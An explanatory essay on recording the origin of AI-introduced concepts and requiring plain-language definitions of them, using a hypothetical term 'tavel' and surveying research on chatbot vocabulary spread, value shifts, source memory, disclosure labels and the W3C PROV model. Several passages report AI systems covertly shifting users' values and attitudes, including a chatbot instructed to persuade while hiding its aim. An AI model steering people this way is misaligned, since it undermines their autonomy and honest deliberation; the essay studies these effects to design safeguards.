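# Recording the origin of AI-introduced terms and requiring plain-language definitions for them

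## What are the two requirements, and what are they meant to prevent?

A provenance record and a translation requirement are safeguards for deliberations in which people work out what they value with the help of advanced AI systems. The provenance record logs who or what introduced each new concept, and how. The translation requirement bars anyone from using a new term until someone has defined it in words the participants already knew. Both exist because an AI system may introduce a concept that no human has had before, and people who adopt a new concept sometimes come to care about different things. If nobody notices this happening, or nobody understands the concept, the AI system's vocabulary may shape the resulting values more than the participants do.

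### Deliberating instead of listing values

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues against the obvious alternative, which is to settle the values first by writing down principles or collecting people's judgements, then training a system to respect them. It argues that any such fixed list will fit badly later, because use of the system creates situations that its makers couldn't foresee. For example, the meaning of "fairness" shifts once AI systems trade in markets. Retraining on fresh judgements doesn't solve the problem, since people express those judgements in the old concepts. The paper describes a system that builds emotional rapport with its users and obtains their consent through a synthetic relationship, a situation for which the people who wrote "respect user autonomy" into the list had no category.

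The other approach leaves the question open and gives people time. When the philosopher Will MacAskill introduced the idea of a "long reflection" in 2018, he imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. Stefan Torges, in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, reports that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months, on the assumption that AI systems would do most of it. Torges has doubts because AI systems can help people reach more accurate beliefs faster, but coming to value something new takes engagement, experience and practice, which happen at human speed. In that slower process an AI system acts roughly as a mentor or coach, and people must learn to tell whether its influence serves or undermines them.

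Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* sketches how a deliberation might work. ("Viatopia" is itself a coined word, for a society on track to some near-best outcome, whatever that may be.) The country that leads in AI convenes a global constitutional convention and gives it a month. If the delegates need longer, they adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. They would base each decision to continue on what they had come to think during the previous period, so a concept they picked up in the first week could affect everything afterwards.

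*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Under that plan, a rule about the vocabulary of human deliberators would have much less to protect. But if people are to keep making the decisions, an AI adviser's good intentions aren't enough. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai points out that even "aligned" systems could corrupt human values by accident, for instance by putting people in situations so novel that their moral development can't keep up.

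Suppose an assembly is debating which memory-altering medicines to permit, and for whom. Its AI adviser introduces a new term, "tavel", meaning a change to a person that the person approves of at every later time, but only because the change took place. For example, a widower takes a drug that erases most of his memories of his marriage. He is glad he took it for the rest of his life, but only because he has lost the memories that would have made him object. A cure for migraine is not a tavel, because although the patient also approves of it for the rest of her life, she would have approved of it even if she had never received it.

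### Words and concepts

A concept here means a way of sorting things. Someone who has the concept can tell well enough what falls under it. A word is a label for a concept, and people can have a concept without a word for it or know a word without having the concept.

Chess players have learned concepts from an AI without being given words for them. Been Kim's *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023) describes work on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Kim's team extracted patterns that guided the program's choice of moves, then tested whether another AI could learn them and discarded 96% on that basis. The team took the patterns that passed further checks to grandmasters, who were shown AlphaZero's moves in sample positions without names or explanations. All the players then did better on positions they hadn't seen, some by a lot, though there were some concepts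 that none of them learned. These come close to alien concepts, meaning concepts an AI system uses that have no counterpart in existing human thought.

Conversely, a delegate may learn to say "tavel" at the right moments and still be unable to classify a new case. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

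Two people can also attach one phrase to different concepts and never find out. *Alignment Games* (2026) gives the example of "a reasonable lunch price", which means $8 to $12 to one person and $5 to $30 to another. They disagree about where the limits are. *Concept Alignment* (2024) describes a deeper disagreement, in which people categorize the same things in different ways. For example, an adult and a small child may fail to agree on a fair division of juice because they don't agree on what counts as more juice.

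An AI-introduced term is a word or phrase that enters human discussion from an AI system. It may be a new word or an old word with a new meaning. Hewitt and colleagues prefer new words. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked sentiment in text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would have reminded people that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

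In an assembly, an old word with a new meaning is more dangerous than a new word. Suppose the adviser had used "consent" instead of "tavel" to mean lasting approval after the event. Few delegates would have thought to ask for a definition. They might then have voted to require the patient's consent to every treatment, and so allowed the treatment of people who had refused it, if they would be glad of it later.

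### How a new concept can change what people care about

A person who learns a new concept usually starts by noticing a feature that was there all along. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a bike lane. Someone who doesn't know that a strip of the street is for bicycles may well stand in it, and an onlooker might conclude that she wants to get hit.

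Rane and colleagues tested how serious such a misreading can be by building mazes with blocks, some of which had passable squares called "notches". Simulated travellers who didn't understand notches walked to their second-choice goal whenever blocks enclosed the first. A program that inferred values from the routes alone concluded, confidently and wrongly, that these travellers preferred the goal they visited more often. A program that also inferred which concepts a traveller had identified the preference correctly, even though the traveller reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. A hundred people who watched the same routes made judgments much closer to the second program's.

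There is a mathematical result as well. Take two learners who infer a person's values from behaviour, one of whom allows for the person's simplified picture of the task while the other assumes the true picture. The gap between their performances on the true task is at most

$$\frac{\gamma \, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $D$ is the largest mismatch between the true workings of the task and the person's picture of them, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. The fraction in front of $D$ equals 90 times the largest reward when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when it is 0.99. A small conceptual mismatch can therefore be very costly where people plan far ahead.

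Rane and colleagues open with a broader claim, that what a person values, and can value, depends on the concepts they use. The maze example doesn't establish this, because its travellers want the same goal whether or not they have the concept of a notch. The concept changes only how they pursue it.

One effect the requirements may be meant to prevent is grouping. "Tavel" covers the widower's drug, but it also seems to cover a religious conversion, and parenthood for someone who never wanted children and is now glad of them. Before the word arrived, nobody in the assembly had a reason to group these cases. Now a judgement about one spreads to the others. A few delegates may grow suspicious of parenthood, but more will probably reason that parenthood is fine, so the drug can't be so bad.

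A short word also makes it easier to compare cases and form new phrases. Hewitt and colleagues observe that having the word "house" lets speakers build "houseboat" and "courthouse", which they could not do with a paragraph describing a house. Similarly, delegates can ask whether one treatment is more of a tavel than another, or draft a clause on tavels in minors. Rival considerations without a name are more awkward to raise, and presumably people raise them less often.

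A new term may also carry a value judgment. Philosophers call a concept thick when it describes and evaluates at once, as "cruel" does. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) coins an openly thick term, since calling one kind of system truly intelligent implies that the others aren't. "Tavel" sounds more neutral, but the phrase "only because" in its definition hints that the approval is hollow. If the adviser's first three examples were all disreputable treatments, people would soon hear the word as a criticism, even though no one had argued that it should be one.

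Familiar concepts raise a related difficulty when the situation is strange enough. Some alignment researchers have hoped to sidestep human values by teaching a system only human concepts. The system would learn from neutral questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and people would then judge its plans by their own values. But a plan may lead to situations where people have never applied those concepts. For example, past use of "injury" doesn't settle whether erasing someone's memory of an assault is an injury. A delegate who prizes an unbroken life story will say it is, while one who cares most about relief from suffering will call it treatment. If people extend concepts this way, according to their values, then knowing all their present concepts isn't enough to predict the extension. It also means that an adviser who proposes an extension is proposing a value judgement,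 even when it looks like classification. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, makes the related point that different ways of extending the concepts in a value system give different verdicts, and that people may care about one way of doing it because it is theirs.

There is a more general argument that new understanding brings new values. A delegate's values can be treated as scores for possible outcomes, and she can score only outcomes she can tell apart. Before she had the concept "tavel", she put all treatments with permanently satisfied patients in one class and gave it, say, a 10. The concept splits that class into cases where the patients would have approved anyway and cases where their approval came from the drug. She may give both a 10 or mark one of them down, but she now has to decide how to score each. She could also refuse to learn the concept and leave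 all such matters to the adviser, but then she would be relying on judgements she can't check, and values other than hers may determine the decisions.

This seems right, but it doesn't show that every new distinction must change somebody's values. Two 10s is a stable answer. Old values also often apply to the new case once someone describes it in familiar terms. A delegate who already objects to brainwashing has views about manufactured approval, even if she has no word for it.

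### Which changes are objectionable

People change their values all the time, and a deliberation would hardly be worth holding if they couldn't. The difficulty is to say which changes are acceptable without just checking whether one likes the result. Asking people afterwards whether they approve won't work because the change may have produced their approval, which is the problem "tavel" highlights.

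In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann instead judges a change in values by how it happens. A change is illegitimate to the extent that the person lacks the ability to direct it and correct its course. A delegate who reads about memory loss for weeks, argues with friends, and slowly comes to care about continuity of memory passes this test. The change is much less legitimate if her adviser chose every example she saw, in an order that swayed her, even if she ends up with the same view.

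*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) presents a dilemma about how a person could direct a change in her own values. If the new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was, and if they don't, the change happens to her and she isn't its author. Callard's solution is that her present efforts can depend on the value she is still trying to acquire.

An AI system can cause harmful changes in a person's values without malice. Ammann describes an AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants. Its guesses improve if the user becomes more predictable, so it may narrow the user's tastes until they always order burger and fries. A long reply to the essay disputes the emphasis on predictability and proposes judging the system's actions by the values the person would have had without the system. The reply concedes that this test might also block good changes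 that only the system could have prompted. This problem is severe for alien concepts, because the test would judge every change they lead to by the values of someone who had never encountered them. Ammann's criterion at least leaves room for such concepts. This matters because, as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* puts it, the aim is to avoid causing illegitimate change without preventing legitimate change.

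### The requirements themselves

Stated exactly, the two requirements are these.

- Provenance: for every new concept that enters the deliberation, the participants keep a log entry stating who or what introduced it, when, from what sources and for what purpose, and how it has changed since.
- Translation: before anyone uses an AI-introduced term in the deliberation, someone defines it in the base vocabulary, which is the stock of words that the participants already understood when the deliberation began.

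The provenance record is meant to show a delegate where the adviser directed her attention. The adviser chose to name approval that depends on the change itself, out of many things it could have named. A delegate who can see this choice can ask what else the adviser might have named. The record also helps her later. If she finds in March that she distrusts a whole class of treatments, she can trace the distrust back to a word she met in January and reconsider it. This assumes that she would check the record and that checking would make a difference, which are empirical questions.

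Grouping and the built-in verdict are the business of the translation requirement. With the definition in front of her in ordinary words, a delegate can work out for herself that some cases of parenthood fall under "tavel", and decide whether the resemblance matters. She can notice how much the phrase "only because" is doing. She can also bring the values she already has to bear on the new distinction. (Logicians have exact tests for whether a definition really does give a term's meaning in older vocabulary.)

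Neither requirement addresses ease of comparison. The assembly may use "tavel" freely once it has defined the word, and defining a short word doesn't make it less handy.

Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, want more new words and argue against relying on the existing vocabulary. Their view conflicts with the translation requirement less than it seems to, because they allow that any concept may be describable in existing language, though perhaps only in a long and cumbersome way. The requirement also lets people use the short word once they have the description. The two positions do conflict when a concept's description would fill a book, or when nobody can find one.

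No published proposal appears to combine the two requirements. The rules for definitions come from logic and the philosophy of science, the practice of recording origins comes from document and data handling, and the concern about value change comes from alignment research. The two requirements have therefore not been tested together, and the case for each has to rest on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

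## Do people notice where their words and ideas came from, and does telling them help?

Recording where a concept came from is worthwhile only if people would otherwise lose track of its origin, and if knowing the origin would change how they treat the concept. The evidence on both points comes mostly from studies of ordinary chatbots and writing assistants. People rarely notice an AI system's influence on their words, and a week later they often can't say which ideas were their own. Telling them they are dealing with an AI changes little, but telling them the AI's goal has worked better, though not every time.

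### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve", and researchers can use these words to trace the program's influence. Writing is poor evidence that people have adopted a word, because they can paste in words they would never say. Spontaneous speech is better evidence. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of AI writing, such as "significant", had become more common in both the talks and the abstracts. But many speakers read from a script, which a chatbot may have helped write.

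Podcasts are less open to this objection. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they later extended with data up to April 2026, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted, about 737,000 hours in all. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had its models polish texts written by people. If $p_{\text{human}}$ is the share of the original texts that contain a word and $p_{\text{GPT}}$ is the share of the polished texts that do, the word's score is

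$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} \;-\; \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

A score of zero means that polishing did not change how common the word was. "Delve" scored very high because the odds that a scientific abstract contained it rose about 380-fold after GPT-3.5 polished the abstracts.

The team then estimated how common each word would have been if ChatGPT had never come out. They based each estimate on a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same path for six years before the release, and which ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They treated any later gap between a word's actual use and the estimate as ChatGPT's effect. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than estimated between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The gap was about 30% in education and business, 9% in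 a general sample, and slightly negative in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overuses most, 28 grew faster in use after the release, 13 of them clearly. The team also found the pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), compared 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Use of twenty words associated with AI rose by roughly 23% overall, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about three uses per million words to about four, which could be chance. The study doesn't estimate how word use would have changed without ChatGPT, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the rise is ordinary language change.

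According to Yakura and colleagues, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the stand-in for its normal level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in the general sample. OpenAI's newer models used the word less, which would explain a return to normal. The further fall is harder to explain that way, because words that ChatGPT avoids didn't generally become rarer in speech. The researchers suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it was widely known as a sign of AI writing.

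If that is right, knowing where the word came from changed what people said. But people seem to have dropped "delve" for fear of sounding like a chatbot, though it was as good a word in 2025 as in 2021. Delegates might avoid a useful concept for the same reason if a provenance record showed that it came from the AI adviser.

This evidence doesn't show whether individual speakers notice changes in their own speech. Yakura told Scientific American, for *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, that he had caught himself saying "delve" more often. His team's experiment suggests that he was unusual in noticing. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" and never "cup". When the players described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the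 time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Only 15 of the 496 people noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary, and most of those 15 attributed it to regional or personal style. People pick up one another's words to a similar degree, so the copying itself isn't sinister. But an assembly can't expect its delegates to report which words they got from the adviser.

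Some users have apparently taken up much stranger vocabulary. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes Reddit accounts that, mostly from April 2025, began posting about "the Spiral" and "recursion", words that chatbots used for a mixture of self-awareness, unity and growth. It also reports that a user and a chatbot would call themselves a "dyad", and that the user might receive the title "Flamebearer". These are much closer to AI-introduced terms than "delve" is, but the evidence is weak. One person browsed Reddit, without counting anything or looking at a comparison group. Chatbots wrote many of the posts, so it often isn't clear that the human had adopted the vocabulary.

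### Shifts in values and attitudes

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes what people care about. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers combined these ratings into a single score, which was higher when a participant put more weight on personal values such as independence and achievement, and lower when they put more weight on social values such as tradition and care for others.

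The groups differed only at the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 read an AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or between a third and a half of a standard deviation. All three chatbots had similar effects. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI in about six minutes.

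This is only partly reassuring. The third questionnaire followed a new dilemma, so nobody knows whether the participants would have gone back to their earlier priorities on the one they had discussed. Delegates return to the same question, with the same adviser, for weeks. Rahman and colleagues leave open whether repeated shifts would fade or add up. And a vote taken straight after the conversation would reflect the shift, however briefly it lasted. (The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from extra time to think.)

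The participants' advice was also closer, in both words and meaning, to their own conversation with the model than to someone else's conversation with it about the same dilemma. Their ratings of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved, so a delegate who likes and trusts her adviser can't infer much from that about whether it has influenced her.

Effects may last longer when someone sets out to produce them. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people talked for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. The change was still there two weeks later. Neutral conversations did not have this effect.

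Writing assistants can shift attitudes too. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested completions that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and felons' right to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's side without their noticing.

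*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. The researchers showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and asked what they had been thinking. The writers had largely stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead judged and developed the ideas on the screen. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but the finding fits the worry about "tavel", because a delegate may judge the adviser's distinction carefully and still never ask what she would have come up with herself.

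### Remembering whose idea it was

Psychologists distinguish remembering an idea from source memory, which is remembering where the idea came from. According to the leading account, people infer the source from clues, such as what they saw at the time or how much effort the thought took, because memories aren't labeled with their origin. When there are few clues, people rely on how familiar or easy the idea feels. A chatbot's fluent suggestions, which a user can edit immediately, leave few clues.

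*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people notice where their words and ideas came from. In the study, 184 adults each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they came up with five ideas of one to three keywords, and afterwards wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. When they had the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, so its contributions stayed separate from their own.

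About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said separately whether the idea and the sentence were their own or came with AI support, and rated their confidence. The researchers hadn't warned them of a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed one was coming. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often people who remembered working on an item were right about its source.

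| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |

When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually believed a week later that the idea had been theirs. Accuracy was lowest in this case, below the 50% expected from guessing.

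People did much worse on mixed work partly because they saw the sentence again but not the keywords, which gave them a direct clue to who wrote the sentence but only an indirect one to who had the idea. Someone who assumed that both came from the same source would be right about every idea in the first two rows of the table and wrong about every idea in the last two. The actual figures tend in the same direction, which suggests that some of the good performance on unmixed work came from inference rather than memory.

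That doesn't explain why people did worse with an AI idea in their own words than with their own idea in the AI's words. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that working on an idea makes people feel they came up with it. A second model, which separates remembering from guessing, supports this. By its estimate, people remembered the source of an idea 39% of the time, compared with 62% for a sentence. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences.

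People also had little sense of when they were wrong. For AI ideas in their own words, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, barely lower than the 85 for work entirely their own, and they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. At the end, they overestimated their overall scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

A deliberation would produce this kind of mixed work all the time. In January the adviser introduces the distinction behind "tavel", and a delegate explains it to her voters in her own words. By February she may think she came up with the distinction herself, and would then have no reason to ask why the adviser raised it.

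The translation requirement could make this worse. Delegates who write the plain-language definitions themselves will probably understand the terms better, but they will also be putting an AI's idea into their own words. An assembly that adopts the requirement therefore has a greater need for a provenance record. A person or system has to record the origin when the concept arrives, because delegates can't reliably reconstruct it later. For rules that require people to disclose their use of AI, Zindulka and colleagues similarly recommend automatic logs, and they advise writers to note where the ideas came from as well as which passages a machine wrote.

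The experiment used only one chatbot, one working session and a delay of about a week, and participants couldn't consult their chat histories, as people often can in practice. The ideas, such as "promote eco-friendly materials", were also forgettable. A delegate might well remember for years who first said "tavel" to her. I'm less optimistic that she would remember where the distinction behind the word came from, because she can restate it without using the word.

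### Labels and notices of intent

The simplest remedy is to tell people that something came from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024 in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

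The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose only 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% accepted it, so the lack of effect wasn't because they missed or disbelieved it. The exception was older readers, who responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

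Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, and used factual messages that may persuade people regardless of who wrote them. They warn that reactions could differ for more personal messages, or as attitudes to AI change. Their sample may also have been too small to detect a slight effect.

Two years later, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller notice. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before a European Union rule took effect that requires chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Each of 1,500 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. It behaved the same way with everyone, and only the notice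 differed.

- With no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100.
- With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, it rose by 6.3 points.

The 0.5-point difference between the first two groups is noise. The estimated difference was 0.06 points in a model that allowed for differences between the policies, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

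The AI label failed because almost everyone already knew they were talking with a chatbot. In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew this, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. But they didn't know that the chatbot was promoting one side and had been instructed to hide it. People who learn that someone is trying to persuade them tend to look for the tactics and argue back, and that seems to have happened here. Those who saw the instructions were more aware of the persuasion, came up with more counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative and judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. However, the researchers measured these reactions after measuring the change in attitudes, so they can't show that the reactions caused the change.

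A provenance record that said only "introduced by the AI adviser on 12 January" would work like the AI label. The delegates already know they have an AI adviser. The useful part of the entry would be its purpose, so the exact content of a record matters.

It is unclear how far the result supports recording purposes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their notice combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal, so they can't tell which of these mattered. People may have reacted mostly to the concealment, in which case an honest purpose such as "to separate two kinds of patient approval" would put nobody on guard. The researchers also tested only one model with one style of persuasion, on policies they had chosen because chatbots could shift opinion on them. They expect the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. Because the accuracy of a notice depends on the honesty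 of the organisation that writes it, they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

A larger problem is that a statement of purpose covers only intended influence. The chatbots in the study of value priorities had instructions not to steer anyone, yet the participants' priorities shifted. Showing participants those instructions would not have warned them and might have reassured them. Wei Dai worries about this kind of accidental influence from well-intentioned systems.

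Less persuasion may also not always be better. The chatbot in the British experiment offered facts and evidence, and some of the 12.6 points may have been a reasonable response to them. The notice may have led people to discount good arguments along with bad ones. In an assembly, delegates could dismiss a sound distinction because they read in the record that the adviser hoped it would affect the vote.

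Experiments on writing assistants give mixed results. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that in a study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, explaining the assistant's bias to people before or after they wrote didn't reduce its effect. This is hard to reconcile with the British result, because a warning about bias also gives people more information than "this is an AI". One possible reason is that people who write with an assistant feel the text is their own and have no opponent to argue with. A delegate who has worked "tavel" into her own speeches is more like them than like someone talking to a campaign's chatbot.

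Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, found another case where awareness didn't change behaviour. Nearly 3,000 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and readers judged the writers by those paragraphs. AI help made writers seem more opinionated and more privileged, among other things. Many writers objected when they learned of these distortions, but they still preferred the AI-assisted text.

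*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), a study of 149 people in India and the United States, reports a more encouraging result. Writers relied less on the AI's suggestions when they saw an overview of the values it had been given. But relying less on suggestions isn't the same as resisting the change in attitude that Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured.

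The case for using the record to reconsider a concept months later is weaker still. The British participants saw the notice before the conversation started. The one experiment here in which people had the influence explained to them afterwards found no benefit, although they couldn't trace a particular belief to a particular suggestion, as they could with a good record.

### From familiar words to new concepts

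These studies measure how often people use certain words, what they remember, and what attitudes and values they report. None introduced people to a new concept and tested whether they adopted it. The players who switched from "cup" to "mug" already had both words and needed only one concept. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did learn something new, but they knew where it came from, and Kim's team tested their play, not what they cared about.

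These effects could be weaker or stronger for new concepts. Only 3% of people noticed the chatbot's synonyms, but far more would probably notice a coined word like "tavel" because it stands out. A coined word also takes effort to learn, which would slow its spread. An old word with a new meaning, such as the redefined "consent", neither stands out nor has to be learned, so delegates might pick up the new use as easily as the players picked up "mug". A concept that regroups familiar cases could have a more lasting effect than a ten-minute conversation, since people would apply it each time such a case came up.

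To test this directly, researchers could teach one group the word "tavel", teach a second group the same distinction in ordinary language without naming it, and teach a third group neither. Before the test, they could show half of each group a record of who introduced the distinction and why, to see whether the record made any difference. Some weeks after the teaching, they could ask everyone to judge the cases of the widower's drug, religious conversion and contentment with parenthood that came late, and to say where they got their way of sorting them.

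## What would a record of a concept's origin have to contain?

To record more than an AI label does, a log entry has to link the concept to the question that prompted it, the material it drew on, the adviser's stated aim and the later decisions that relied on it. Software engineers already have a standard way of recording these links, though they use it mostly for documents and data.

### The PROV model

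The standard is *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM* has three basic types.

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects. W3C's examples include a file, a car and an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

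Past-tense relations link entities, activities and agents. An entity "was generated by" an activity, an activity "used" an entity or "was associated with" an agent, and one entity "was derived from" another.

For concepts, "was derived from" matters most, but the standard covers it in the least detail. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint and never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Derivation requires influence, and whoever writes the record has to decide whether there was any. An adviser that opened forty documents before it coined "tavel" used all forty, but the concept may derive from two of them or from none.

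An association can also refer to a plan, the steps an agent intends to take towards some goal, and a stated purpose fits naturally there. A set of entries also counts as an entity, so people can log who wrote the record and when.

### A sample record for "tavel"

Suppose the adviser coins "tavel" on 12 January. A delegate objects that the definition covers parenthood, which nobody wants to regulate, and the assembly narrows the term to medical treatments. The full record might look like this.

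| Field | Entry | Place in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Introducer | The assembly's AI adviser, with model name and version | Agent |
| Date | 12 January, 10:20 | Time of generation |
| Prompting question | "Which of these drugs leave patients satisfied for good?" | Entity that started the activity |
| Sources | Two hospital follow-up studies and a convert's memoir, all retrieved that morning; no known source for the distinction itself | "Used", and "was derived from" where there was influence |
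| Stated purpose | To separate two kinds of patient approval | Plan |
| Alternatives offered | Treatments nobody can reverse; treatments the patient had refused beforehand | None |
| Definition, version 1 | A change to a person that the person approves of at every later time, but only because the change took place | Attribute of the entity |
| Definition, version 2 (3 February) | The same, but limited to changes that a medical treatment brings about | Revision, a type of derivation |
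| Objections | 20 January: version 1 covers parenthood | None |
| Later uses | Draft of clause 12, 17 February, version 2 | "Used" |

In PROV's own notation, the core of the record takes a few lines:

```
entity(tavel-1, [ prov:type="concept" ])
entity(tavel-2, [ prov:type="concept" ])
agent(adviser, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
wasStartedBy(session-4, question-9, -, 2027-01-12T10:05:00)
wasAssociatedWith(session-4, adviser, purpose-1)
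wasGeneratedBy(tavel-1, session-4, 2027-01-12T10:20:00)
wasDerivedFrom(tavel-2, tavel-1, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])
used(drafting-clause-12, tavel-2, -)
```

A program can follow these links from clause 12 back to the question that prompted the word, or from the word forward to every clause that relies on it.

Two rows have no equivalent in the PROV standard. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, explains that objections are missing because PROV describes how things came about, while "supports" and "contradicts" depend on comparing what those things mean. *LLMography* (2026) adds that PROV doesn't specify how to record the course of a conversation with an AI, including corrections and rejected alternatives. An assembly would have to add both relations itself, which is normal practice. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), for example, extends the standard to AI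 agents that steer automated workflows.

The alternatives are worth recording because they show a delegate what else the adviser could have named. The adviser may be unable to report reliably what it considered, so the assembly can require it to offer several distinctions each time and record the ones the delegates did not choose.

The stated purpose is the least reliable entry. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that provenance can establish where an AI agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why it acts as it does. For example, a cryptographic signature can confirm which model produced the word "tavel", but not whether the real aim was "to separate two kinds of patient approval". The record should therefore attribute the purpose to whoever stated it, and someone other than the adviser should write the remaining fields.

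### Existing designs

Nobody seems to have built a record like this for concepts, but several neighbouring designs cover parts of it.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that would trace the provenance of claims. It would break a document into single claims, follow each one's citations back to the original data, check for circular citations, and score the reliability of every link. A reader could tap a claim to see its whole chain of sources. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but expects that errors would build up when one AI judgement rests on another, and that full coverage would be expensive.

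The scoring doesn't apply to concepts. A claim such as "Most patients stay satisfied for ten years" is true or false, and the data behind it can be good or bad, but no data could show the definition of "tavel" to be false. The treatment of gaps does apply. If nobody can trace an AI's statement to a source, Forethought would count the AI as a weak source, which gives developers a reason to make their systems easier to trace.

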